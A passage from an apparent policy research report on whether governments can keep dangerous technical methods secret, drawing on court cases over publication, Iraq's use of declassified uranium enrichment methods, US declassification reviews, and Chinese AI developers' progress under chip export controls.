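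The claim that skills can decay is harder to test, since no country has stopped making nuclear weapons for long and then started again. Dennis gives a reason to doubt that a new team would have to repeat all the earlier work. In the early days of PCR, a technique for copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands". Companies later built that skill into machines anyone could buy. Centrifuges likewise came to require less specialist skill as ordinary industry improved. So even if a weapons laboratory loses its experts, outside technology may make some of their skills unnecessary.

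### What the courts left unsettled

Because the government dropped its case, no appeals court ruled on whether Warren was right. His preliminary ruling as a trial judge doesn't bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the government can enforce the Atomic Energy Act against people who have never seen a classified document.

Courts faced a similar question again in the 1990s, when the government required a license to export encryption software, which included posting it online. The Justice Department had warned in 1978 that it would be unconstitutional to use export rules to stop private scientists from publishing their ideas about cryptography. Officials tried to separate ideas from working code. The State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a book that contained printed encryption programs, but not a disk with the same programs. A federal judge upheld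 that decision in 1996.

Other judges were less willing to defer. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled in 1999 that the license requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on a mathematician who wanted to publish his encryption code. The court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the appeals court in Cincinnati held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that the government may have more room to regulate code because code also makes computers do things. Neither case produced a final ruling on whether the government may stop people from publishing dangerous software.

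The export rules exempt published research. Under the Commerce Department's 2016 wording, technology counts as published once the public can get it and freely pass it on, for example from a library, an open conference or a website. A related exemption covers research that scientists intend to publish, as long as they have not accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons. Some encryption software is not exempt.

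A company may therefore need a license to email a controlled method to an engineer in Beijing, but the method is no longer controlled once the company posts it publicly. The department took the same approach in January 2025, when it wrote a rule restricting exports of the most advanced AI models' weights but left out weights that developers had published. That May, it announced that it would not enforce the rule.

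### A ban on publishing AI methods

Fischer, Leung and colleagues ranked ten ways the American government might control AI for national security in *AI Policy Levers* (2021), and put a law like the one on Restricted Data last. They saw no obvious motive for such a law and noted that many legal experts would consider it unconstitutional. They wrote before the chip controls of 2022. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which borrows from the Restricted Data rules, now provides a motive, but the constitutional objection still applies.

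To stop an AI paper, a government would probably have to show, as in the *Progressive* case, that publication would cause grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm. That would be difficult for a method that only makes training cheaper. An evader would have to read the paper, get the method to work, train a dangerous model on hidden chips and do damage with it, while thousands of other readers used the method for ordinary purposes.

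Warren accepted a chain of events almost as long, since a country would have needed atomic bombs and a huge industrial program to use Morland's article. His comparison of mistakes would also help a government that believed advanced AI could kill everyone. But the same reasoning could justify suppressing almost anything with a small chance of causing a catastrophe, and higher courts might well reject it.

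Even a lawful ban would be hard to enforce. Fischer and colleagues note that AI researchers put new work online almost immediately, so a censor might not see a paper until others had copied it. Suing afterward would draw attention to the method, as the 1979 suit over the hydrogen bomb article did. Fischer and colleagues considered having researchers voluntarily submit drafts for government review, as cryptographers and biologists have done, but expected few to take part unless the risks became much more immediate and severe.

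The government has a stronger position with people who have agreed to keep secrets. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to let the agency review his writing before publication. An American regime could ask for similar promises from the staff of companies that receive secret government work, and perhaps from companies that need a license for a large training run, though nobody has tested the second idea in court. Companies can also keep their own methods secret without a law requiring it. None of these arrangements would bind a university scientist or hobbyist who found the same method independently, as Hansen did with the hydrogen bomb.

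## Iraq's use of declassified enrichment methods and the American secrecy reviews of the 1990s

In 1991, United Nations inspectors found a secret uranium enrichment program in Iraq. It relied mainly on a method that the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb, abandoned after the war and largely declassified. The inspectors seized the program's monthly progress reports and questioned the people who had run it, so the evidence of how a government used released information is much more direct here than for India's reprocessing plant or the centrifuge.

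### Why Iraq chose an abandoned method

Iraq bought a research reactor from France in 1976. Israel believed the reactor was meant to make plutonium for bombs and destroyed it in an air strike in June 1981. Iraq couldn't buy a replacement, and later that year its leaders decided to enrich uranium in secret. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the British-educated physicist who ran the enrichment program, told inspectors that the program could not have gone ahead without the Israeli attack.

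Jaffar's scientists chose electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to sort uranium atoms by weight. The Manhattan Project had used this method in machines called calutrons, but they were slow and inefficient, and the United States gave it up soon after the war. A 1958 book described the equipment, the problems that most troubled the wartime scientists, and how to overcome them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *If Iraq Can Go Nuclear, Any Third-Rate Power Can* (1991).

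An Iraqi study from 1981 gives the reasons for the choice. Albright (1997) lists them in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, drawing on Iraqi documents and his own work with the inspectors. The open literature described the method well, export controls did not cover the main equipment, and Iraqi workshops could make the prototypes. Large stationary machines also suited inexperienced engineers better than centrifuges, which the study described as too difficult. But the method needed years of research and a lot of labor, and it wasted uranium. It also used a great deal of electricity, though Davis and Kay, who both served on the inspection teams, point out in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that Iraq had plenty of cheap hydroelectric power.

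Publication was therefore one of several attractions, and it might have mattered little if the equipment had been on the control lists. Iraq's second choice, gaseous diffusion, offers a rough comparison. The United States had kept a crucial part of that method, the barrier, secret since the Smyth Report. Mahdi Obeidi, who later ran Iraq's centrifuge program, led the diffusion work for several years. According to Khidhir Hamza, a senior scientist in the weapons program, Obeidi's team never enriched uranium, even in the laboratory. The electromagnetic team did so in January 1986.

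Iraq is one of the few cases in the nuclear record where the same government tried a declassified enrichment method and a partly secret one, diffusion, in the same years, and it got much further with the declassified one. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of secrecy, because diffusion is harder in other ways and the Iraqis told inspectors they had also worried that buying supplies for it would attract attention.

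### What the Iraqis took from the literature

Davis and Kay found that the electromagnetic program started from unclassified Manhattan Project data and then went through several generations of prototypes. Albright and O'Neill (1999), in *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies*, a report for the US Department of Energy, describe how Iraq collected publications. In 1984 an Iraqi agent borrowed a student's identity card at the University of Wisconsin and photocopied more than 300 documents in the library. Front companies in Europe spent several million dollars on books and back issues of journals.

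Most of this comes from Hamza, and Albright and O'Neill warn that his testimony had gaps and inconsistencies he never cleared up. For example, he wrote that the Manhattan Project reports were generally useful but too vague to solve the hardest problems. In interviews, however, he said that they had shown the Iraqis how to deal with a persistent electrical fault, and that the main plant's builders had copied the American solution. Perhaps the reports helped with some problems and not others.

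The Iraqis also had to decide which publications to believe. Hamza said they found wrong equations in a Manhattan Project textbook and couldn't tell whether the errors were deliberate. They began to doubt other American data and ran experiments to check it, so the publications saved them less time. They later learned that many of the numbers had been correct.

Another Iraqi scientist, Imad Khadouri, traced the program back to Atoms for Peace. In a television interview, excerpted in MEMRI's *Iraqi Nuclear Scientist Imad Khadouri Reviews Saddam's Nuclear Program* (2009), he said that the United States had given Iraq a nuclear library in 1956 that included Manhattan Project reports. He found the reports in a chest in 1987 and said they "really brought us forward". The program had chosen its method six years before he found them, so they can't have started it. Khadouri was speaking long afterward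 and misdated the January 1991 bombing to February, so his account is better evidence that the library existed than of how much time it saved.

Iraqi engineers built magnets that were in some respects better than the wartime American ones, and they added modern electronic controls. They adapted magnet design software from CERN, the European physics laboratory. A Yugoslav company put up the buildings of the main plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and Iraqi builders then used the same plans for a second plant at Ash Sharqat. European foundries cast the largest iron parts in rough form, and Iraqi factories finished them. The separate centrifuge program relied much more on foreign experts, mainly Germans.

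Kay (1993), in a talk about his inspections, said Iraq's most important talent was management. Its buyers didn't need a finished instrument if they could get the parts from three countries and had people to organize the assembly.

### How foreign intelligence missed it

The program employed about 20,000 people, and American analysts had photographs of its main plant. According to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, the analysts misread the photographs partly because they didn't expect anyone to use calutrons, which they considered too slow and inefficient. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* explains that they also assumed a plant that was so large and used so much power would be easy to spot.

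Tarmiya looked like an ordinary factory because it had no security fence, no air defenses and no visible power supply. Iraq had buried the power cables and closed the whole surrounding area to civilians. Kay blames "mirror imaging", the habit of assuming that other countries do things the way one's own does. He recalls an inspector from an American weapons laboratory who insisted that a building could not be a bomb workshop because it didn't meet US workplace safety standards.

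International inspectors also missed the program. Twice a year, the IAEA visited the Tuwaitha research center, where Iraq was testing its prototypes. Its inspectors went to three places within 100 meters of each other and, Kay says, never asked to enter any of the other 80 or so buildings.

Tarmiya was discovered mostly by accident. During the 1991 war an American pilot hit it with leftover weapons, and later photographs showed people hurriedly removing equipment. American forces then destroyed the site without knowing what it was for. After the war a defector described the electromagnetic project, and in June Iraqi security men shot at inspectors who were photographing a truck convoy carrying its parts away. Iraq then declared its enrichment programs.

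Analysts and inspectors could read the declassified reports as easily as the Iraqis could, but they gained no advantage from publication because they had dismissed the method. Davis and Kay say that independent experts made the same mistake, and that nobody had allowed for how much modern electronics could improve a machine from the 1940s.

### How close Iraq came to a bomb

The first estimates put Iraq close to a bomb. The Los Angeles Times article reported that knowledgeable people thought Iraq would have tested one before the end of 1991. Davis and Kay wrote in 1992 that the electromagnetic plant had put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Kay later said that Saddam Hussein would have had bombs when he invaded Kuwait in August 1990 if he had aimed for three to five weapons instead of twenty a year.

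Albright's analysis of the progress reports makes these claims hard to accept for electromagnetic separation. Tarmiya was supposed to have 90 machines and make about 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. By January 1991 it had eight machines, which ran at about 5% of the planned rate in their best month. Inspectors had at first overestimated the prototypes at Tuwaitha because they mistook an Iraqi statistic for the share of time the machines ran at full output. That share was actually about 15% in 1990.

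Iraq had made about 1.3 kilograms of slightly enriched uranium in all, containing roughly 75 grams of the lighter uranium-235 atoms. That was about half a percent of the uranium-235 in the 15 kilograms it wanted. Albright thought that, starting from natural uranium, Iraq could not have made its first 15 kilograms before mid-1993, and probably would have needed at least a year or two more. Starting from partly enriched uranium could have saved about a year. Iraq would therefore have needed around thirteen years after choosing its method to make that much, while the Manhattan Project had invented the method and put it to use in about four.

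After invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel it already held under international safeguards. This was its shortest route to a bomb, and it didn't depend on the published method. Iraq hoped to have a weapon within six months. The program was several months behind when the bombing stopped it, and inspectors thought Iraq might have finished a device by the middle or end of 1991 if it had solved some remaining technical problems.

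The electromagnetic program was slow mainly because Iraq had trouble making and running the machines. Parts were unreliable or badly made, and trained staff were scarce. Hamza said that buying equipment was easy but installing and maintaining it was not, and that "Iraqi technicians were not that good". Iraq was also laying the plant's foundations while Jaffar's team was still working out the size of the machines. Kay thought the program would have gone better if the physicists had spent less time thinking of improvements.

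Nobody has estimated how much longer Iraq would have taken without the American reports. The reports helped Iraq pick a method and probably shortened its early research. Iraq might have chosen the same method anyway, since several other countries had used it and the basic physics was well known. By 1990 its engineers were struggling with faults in their own machines, and the reports were less useful for fixing those.

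### Old methods for poorly equipped countries

The physicist Peter Zimmerman called Iraq's approach "bronze medal technology". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Proliferation* (1994) explains that a country trying to frighten its neighbors does better to succeed with an old method than to fail with the latest one.

The leader in a technology may abandon a method for reasons that don't apply to others. The United States was building a large arsenal, so it cared about the cost of each kilogram of uranium. Iraq wanted much less uranium and was willing to waste labor, electricity and ore to get it, as long as it could buy or make the equipment. The method had also become easier while it was neglected, because pumps and other parts that were exotic in 1945 had become commonplace. Kay noticed the same thing with software. American weapons designers thought Iraq's computer programs were primitive,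 but veterans of the early American and British programs told him the software was much better than what they had used.

An official deciding whether to release an old method therefore learns little from the fact that his own country no longer uses it. He needs to know what a likely evader can buy, make and operate. Likewise, a leading AI company may drop a training method because it is slow on the newest chips or takes too much of its engineers' time, but a group with older chips and engineers with more time might still want it.

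The Foreign Policy Research Institute expected other countries to follow Iraq, but they mostly haven't used calutrons. Iran, Libya and North Korea turned to centrifuges, which are easier to hide, and Khadouri thought Iran had learned this from Iraq's experience.

### Fewer secrets and higher fences

Iraq's choice came to light just as American officials were reconsidering what to keep secret. During the Cold War they had worried mainly about the Soviet Union, whose scientists already knew how to build older kinds of bombs. In a 1995 report, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, pointed out that the new concern was less skilled countries, which might find older, simpler designs most suitable. Other secrets had become less important, such as the size of American uranium and plutonium stocks, which might once have interested Soviet war planners but would hardly help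 a country build its first bomb.

The Department of Energy, which had inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's secrets, had its own reasons to release more. Many Americans distrusted it because of the pollution and health risks around its weapons plants. In December 1993 Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, began an Openness Initiative that released information on subjects including the history of nuclear tests and the production of bomb material. A conservative columnist compared her first announcement, on December 7, to the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Belfer Center's *Secrecy Versus Openness*, the proceedings of a 1999 Harvard workshop, includes a history of the initiative by Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists.

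The National Academies recommended strict limits on information that a terrorist or a would-be nuclear state could exploit, and more openness about the rest. Supporters of this policy called it building "higher fences around narrower areas". According to their report, inspectors had found no sign that Iraq knew much Restricted Data. Hamza later said that a few of the reports Iraq obtained on diffusion barriers carried American secrecy stamps, but he couldn't say how Iraq got them. If the inspectors were right, secrecy had kept most Restricted Data from Iraq, which had still made considerable progress using unrestricted information.

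The report also described a "ratchet effect": officials tend to keep too much secret, even when their superiors tell them to be open, because they can later release a document they wrongly withheld but can't take back one they wrongly released. The Department of Energy tried to overcome this with a review of all its secrecy rules, led by Albert Narath, a former director of Sandia National Laboratories. Narath's group reported in January 1997, and the department later accepted about 90% of the declassifications the group proposed. Aftergood knew of no other agency that had reexamined its secrets so thoroughly.

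To apply the lesson of Iraq, these reviewers would have needed to know where other countries were stuck. One participant in the Harvard workshop said the intelligence agencies had consistently failed to tell the department what particular countries needed or were looking for. Albright and O'Neill recommended that officials learn what these bottlenecks were and protect the information that would help countries overcome them. They considered it hopeless to recall most of what was already public. They also wanted governments to agree on a common list of secrets, because any country could undercut the others by publishing.

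### The search through released files

In 1995 President Clinton ordered agencies to release most historical files more than 25 years old, even if nobody had read them. His order exempted nuclear weapons secrets, but clerks had sometimes filed these among ordinary papers. By autumn 1998 the government had declassified about 600 million pages, and officials had found some Restricted Data among them. Congress then passed an amendment by Senator Jon Kyl that stopped agencies from releasing files unread unless they were "highly unlikely" to contain nuclear secrets.

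In 1999, allegations emerged that China had stolen American warhead designs. Spies can steal files that are still classified, but Trent Lott, the Senate majority leader, linked the alleged espionage to O'Leary's initiative, and Congress extended Kyl's rule to files that were already public. The Department of Energy had to arrange a search of 450 million pages with no extra money.

The office that oversees government secrecy had argued against such caution. It said agencies had released more than 300 million pages over 25 years, mostly without reading each one, with no evidence of harm. That lack of evidence is only partly reassuring, because outsiders discovered Iraq's use of declassified enrichment methods only after Iraq had lost the 1991 Gulf War. Kenneth Baker, an Energy Department official, warned that some of the misfiled papers contained design information that would be valuable to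 countries such as India and Pakistan.

But the search was poorly aimed. Officials withdrew some records for about 20 years. The National Security Archive (2023) found that these included telegrams about returning Okinawa to Japan that didn't mention nuclear weapons, and it complains that nobody first worked out which old secrets were still worth keeping. At the Harvard workshop, Narath admitted that the department had perhaps become a little too open after the Cold War, but most participants thought the search was taking staff away from more important secrets. The following June, Los Alamos disclosed that it had temporarily lost two computer drives containing weapon designs.

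### The captured Iraqi files

In March 2006, while harmless American telegrams were still unavailable because of that search, the US government opened a website for documents it had captured in Iraq. The site was meant to hold millions of pages, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Access to Saddam-era documents cut* (2006). The documents included about a dozen papers from Iraq's nuclear research before 1991, with diagrams and equations. IAEA officials complained to the Americans in the autumn, according to the Daily Star's *US posted Iraqi nuclear bomb documents on Internet* (2006).

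The director of national intelligence suspended the site on November 2, after *The New York Times* asked about the complaints. The newspaper quoted experts who called the papers "a basic guide to building an atom bomb". Republicans said the papers showed how dangerous Saddam had been, and Democrats called their release a political ploy.

Officials had reviewed and cleared the documents before posting them. Secrecy News' *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site* (2006), from the Federation of American Scientists, said the newspaper had exaggerated, noting that people had said much the same about the Smyth Report and the *Progressive* article, and that the basics of bomb design had long been public. This is a good reply to the claim that the papers gave away the secret of the bomb, but a weaker one to the worry that they might help an existing program stuck on a particular problem,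 as Hamza said the Manhattan Project reports had helped his. The Iraqi papers might even have suited such a program better than those reports, since the Iraqis had also worked without the best equipment.

There is no public evidence that any weapons program used the nuclear papers in the collection. But the site had been open since the spring, and closing it did not remove copies that visitors had already made. Newspapers around the world had also reported that the papers were there and worth looking for.

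## Chinese AI developers under chip controls, 2022 to 2026

Iraq's scientists combined published American methods with whatever equipment they could buy or make. Chinese AI companies have been in a somewhat similar position since October 2022, when the United States stopped selling them the best AI chips. They are the closest real example of developers who are short of chips and can read whatever other people publish. They aren't evaders in the full sense, because they work openly, have government support and bought many of their chips legally.

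The 2022 rules covered chips that were fast and could exchange data with each other quickly. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, and sold it in China until the United States banned it in October 2023. Washington has since tightened and loosened the rules several times. In 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, another chip made for China, then let them resume, and that December it said it would allow the stronger H200. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Commerce Department rule of November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. The rule restricts sales to outside data centers in countries under arms embargoes and requires licenses for five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Political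 Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), quoting *The Wall Street Journal*, lists the five as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. The rule took effect on November 19, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), too late to affect the models Chinese companies had already released.

### What went into DeepSeek's models

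DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released a language model called V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model called R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 is V3 with extra training that taught it to work through a problem step by step before answering. In *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, Epoch AI judged R1 roughly level on benchmarks with o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model. Alarmed investors sold technology shares.

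DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about 55 days. Epoch AI calculates from the model's size and the amount of training text that this took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) puts V3's full training at 2.788 million chip-hours, or roughly $5.5 million. That figure covers only V3's official training and excludes earlier research and experiments, according to a DeepSeek warning quoted in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*.

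DeepSeek later reported that the extra training for R1, on top of V3, cost only $294,000 and used 512 H800s, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for about twelve days of training on those chips. Epoch AI's database lists R1's total training compute, including V3's, as 4 × 10^24 FLOP. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI guesses that o1 took ten times as much, but calls that number speculative.

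Nvidia could legally sell H800s in China for part of 2023, so DeepSeek didn't need smuggled chips for the training runs it described. Its published figures don't show what it used for its experiments.

Most of V3's methods came from other people's papers. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, counted 17 pre-training methods in V3 and found that DeepSeek had developed five of them. That count may overstate DeepSeek's share, because companies tend to cite their own work. V3 is a transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. It is also a mixture of experts, a model divided into many parts, only a few of which process any given piece of text. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. Google researchers had published much of the early work on using mixtures of experts in large language models. V3 was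 also trained to predict several words ahead, an idea DeepSeek adapted from a paper by Meta researchers.

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes some important methods that DeepSeek developed itself. One compresses a model's record of the text it has already read, so long documents take less memory to process. Another spreads work evenly among the experts. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computing to train as V3 and did much worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributes the difference to V3's better methods, and perhaps to better data.

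Other methods dealt directly with the H800's slow links. The chips training a mixture of experts have to send each other data constantly, and Epoch AI calculates that with a naive setup these transfers could have taken longer than the 55-day run. DeepSeek's engineers scheduled the transfers during calculations and arranged for experts on nearby chips to work on the same text. Even so, the chips ran at only about 23% of their top speed. American developers with H100s had less need for these methods.

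DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 using a training method it had published earlier. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a program scores them, for example by checking a mathematical result. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes this method and the later stages, which included training on a few thousand readable examples because the first version mixed languages and was hard to follow.

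The remaining possible source is the output of American models. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers from its Claude models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on China, says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect such answers. The committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on this material. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) reports that DeepSeek denies R1 learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but accepts that the web pages used to train V3 would have included some AI-written text.

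DeepSeek tested such copying by training smaller Alibaba models on R1's answers. One with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3%. One with 1.5 billion scored 33.8% on hard science questions, less than half of R1's 71.5%. Epoch AI concludes, without much confidence, that copying outputs can cut the necessary computing several-fold but probably not tenfold.

Training a model on a finished model's answers can take much less computation than repeating the original training. In one of R1's last stages, DeepSeek trained V3 on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by an earlier version of R1. By Epoch AI's usual formula, this took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/200 of Epoch's estimate for the main reasoning stage. An evader that can collect answers from a finished reasoning model may therefore save more computation than one that has only the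 paper describing how to train it. Keeping methods secret doesn't prevent this if the company still sells access to the model and shows its reasoning.

### Four months from o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024, and Epoch AI dates the full version to December 17. R1 followed a little over four months after the preview and about five weeks after the full model. OpenAI had said that it trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and that o1 did better when it spent longer reasoning. It didn't publish the training recipe, but competitors learned from the announcement that such a model was possible and roughly how to build one, much as foreign physicists had learned from the Smyth Report which routes to a bomb had worked.

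OpenAI's secrecy about the recipe can have delayed DeepSeek by at most four months, counting from the preview. OpenAI must have had the method for some time before that, so its full head start was longer. DeepSeek was unusually well prepared. According to Epoch AI, it had spent 2024 developing most of what R1 needed, and most of the difficulty was in having a good, cheap base model. A group starting from nothing in 2024 would have taken longer, but such a group can now download V3, whose weights DeepSeek published.

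### The gap between Chinese and American models

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model that led the index was American. Chinese models reached the same scores seven months later on average, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

Measurements from 2026 differ on how far Chinese models trail American ones. In May, CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. Epoch AI finds that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed ones. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat two leading American models in tests of building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

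But Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In another kind of test, the American models were able to run code of their choosing on the target in about 20 of 41 attempts, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

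Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between US and Chinese models at 6% in June, down from 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state-owned newspaper. These percentages are hard to convert into months of lag because scores bunch together as a test becomes easy for every good model.

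Measuring the American lead in time is more useful to a regime worried about a particular capability. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that in September 2026 an American developer tested the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company under US trade restrictions. The model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. This cyberattack capability therefore spread from a restricted model to one that anyone could download in about five months. The committee no longer considers it safe to assume a six-month lead.

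On most of these measures, the best Chinese models in 2026 were four to eight months behind, and closer in some kinds of coding. Comparing only public models may make the American lead look smaller than it is, because American companies hold back some of their best ones.

### Methods that work better at large scale

A method that helps a company with 100,000 chips might do little for a group with a hundred. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing modern methods from a small transformer one at a time and measuring how much more computing it then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the methods had reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have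 given 21.7, so the savings partly overlapped.

Gundlach and colleagues next trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes to see whether the transformer's advantage grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers extended this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly what a notable model used in 2023. At that scale, they estimate that the methods they studied had cut the necessary computing by a factor of 3,360 compared with an LSTM. The transformer and the discovery that developers should increase training text as fast as model size accounted for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale, and both help more as models grow. At small scale, the total reduction was less than 100-fold, even with generous allowances for methods they hadn't tested.

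The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figure of 3,360 depends on a long extrapolation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the common estimate of threefold progress a year, fitted data on past models and found almost no effect of this kind. Gundlach and colleagues' analysis also ends in 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

If the paper is right, better methods have helped large developers much more than small ones. This should give little reassurance to a regime worried about small evaders, because the paper's small scale is only about 10^15 or 10^16 FLOP, which the draft treaty's sixteen H100s could perform in less than a second. In ten days those chips could reach 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, where the estimated gain is in the thousands. An evader of this size would therefore get most of the transformer's benefit. It would miss only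 a future method whose advantage appears in much bigger runs, at perhaps 10^26 FLOP.

Future methods might also suit small clusters better. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods that favor large scale because they were building ever larger models. Researchers who expected to stay short of chips would probably look for different methods.

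### How much computing it takes to find a method

An evader could also look for new methods itself, and Barnett estimated in his paper how much computing that would take. He listed 36 pre-training methods used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they were based on. For each method, he added up the FLOP of every training run in the original paper's experiments and noted how powerful the hardware was. Nine needed almost no FLOP, mostly because they did the same mathematics faster, so researchers could check them without training a whole model.

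The amounts are small by today's standards. The table shows how long the draft treaty's sixteen H100s would take to repeat the experiments behind some of these methods, assuming the speed used in the treaty's calculations.

| Method | What it does | FLOP in the original experiments | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into pieces | 9.0 × 10^18 | 9 minutes |
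| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of the model | 4.0 × 10^19 | 42 minutes |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps training stable | 1.4 × 10^20 | 2.4 hours |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up part of the transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 | 11 hours |

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 methods researchers could still have found with limited compute. Capping total FLOP at the amount used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half, as would capping hardware at eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone probably won't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which already have enough chips for this research.

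Barnett's figures leave out a lot of computing. Papers rarely report failed experiments, and other researchers often have to test a method at larger scale before anyone relies on it. He couldn't include the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI, and he left out later stages of training, such as the one that produced R1. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that the missing part is large. Researchers under a cap would waste less computing, though. Barnett thinks they would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

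The computing needed to develop new methods has also grown, about 2.5-fold a year among methods that needed a significant amount. If that continues, the typical new method in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP to develop, or two years on the sixteen H100s. Caps would then slow research more than they would have in the past.

Gundlach and colleagues are more optimistic that limits on computing would slow progress, partly because a method that works well at large scale may look unimpressive in small tests. The transformer is a counterexample to the strong form of this argument. It accounts for most of the gain in their calculation, yet its inventors ran their experiments on a single machine with eight chips, though other researchers needed far more computing to find out how good it was.

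### Which published methods would help an evader

An evader with few chips gains most from a paper when the method took a lot of computing to find but takes little to use, because the paper gives it the results of experiments it didn't have enough chips to run. For example, researchers had to train many models to work out how much text to use for a model of a given size, but anyone can apply their findings with simple arithmetic. An evader gains less from a method that took little computing to find, since it might have found that one anyway.

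Some methods that took a lot of hardware to develop would be of little use to a small group. Barnett's list includes ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training among many chips. Developing it took almost no FLOP but required hardware equal to about 50 H100s, and it only helps someone who has many chips. DeepSeek's techniques for hiding slow transfers between 2,048 chips would do little for a group with one or two machines. They would be valuable to an evader with several thousand smuggled chips of mixed quality, who would also face slow transfers.

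Methods for training a reasoning model are easier for others to reuse. An evader can start with someone else's published weights and skip pre-training, which is by far the largest expense, but it would still need engineers who could make the method work. Interconnects estimated that only three to five other laboratories had matched DeepSeek on many of its engineering tricks, and much of that skill is tacit.

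### Did scarcity or publication help Chinese developers more?

One interpretation is that the controls made Chinese developers more efficient, and that open research gave them the means. *The DeepSeek Series* (Mohanty, 2025) describes saving money and memory, and training large models on limited hardware, as main themes of DeepSeek's papers. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts likewise think American companies spend heavily on computing to get the best performance, while Chinese companies economize. V3's elaborate system for moving data between H800s fits this account well, since DeepSeek would have had less reason to build it for faster chips.

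The rest of V3's design fits the scarcity explanation less well. Its compressed memory makes the model cheaper to run on any chip, which a small company competing on price would want even without export controls. DeepSeek might have done better with more chips. Nobody can observe what it would have built without the controls, so the evidence can't show how much of its efficiency came from scarcity.

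Epoch AI favors the other interpretation, that computing power still decides who leads. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A published method that helps everyone equally leaves that ratio unchanged. Epoch AI also doubts that companies with few chips invent methods faster. Those companies have more reason to take risks, but rich companies can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Google and OpenAI produced many of the most important advances, including the transformer and reasoning models. Epoch AI thinks copying other models' outputs is the only shortcut that clearly helps companies with few chips more than those with many.

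Epoch AI wrote this in April 2026 and did not expect the gap to narrow much for two or three years. The summer's results suggest that the gap narrowed sooner than it forecast, but Epoch AI may still be right about the cause. Chinese companies may have narrowed the gap by collecting more outputs or by getting more chips, including smuggled and rented ones.

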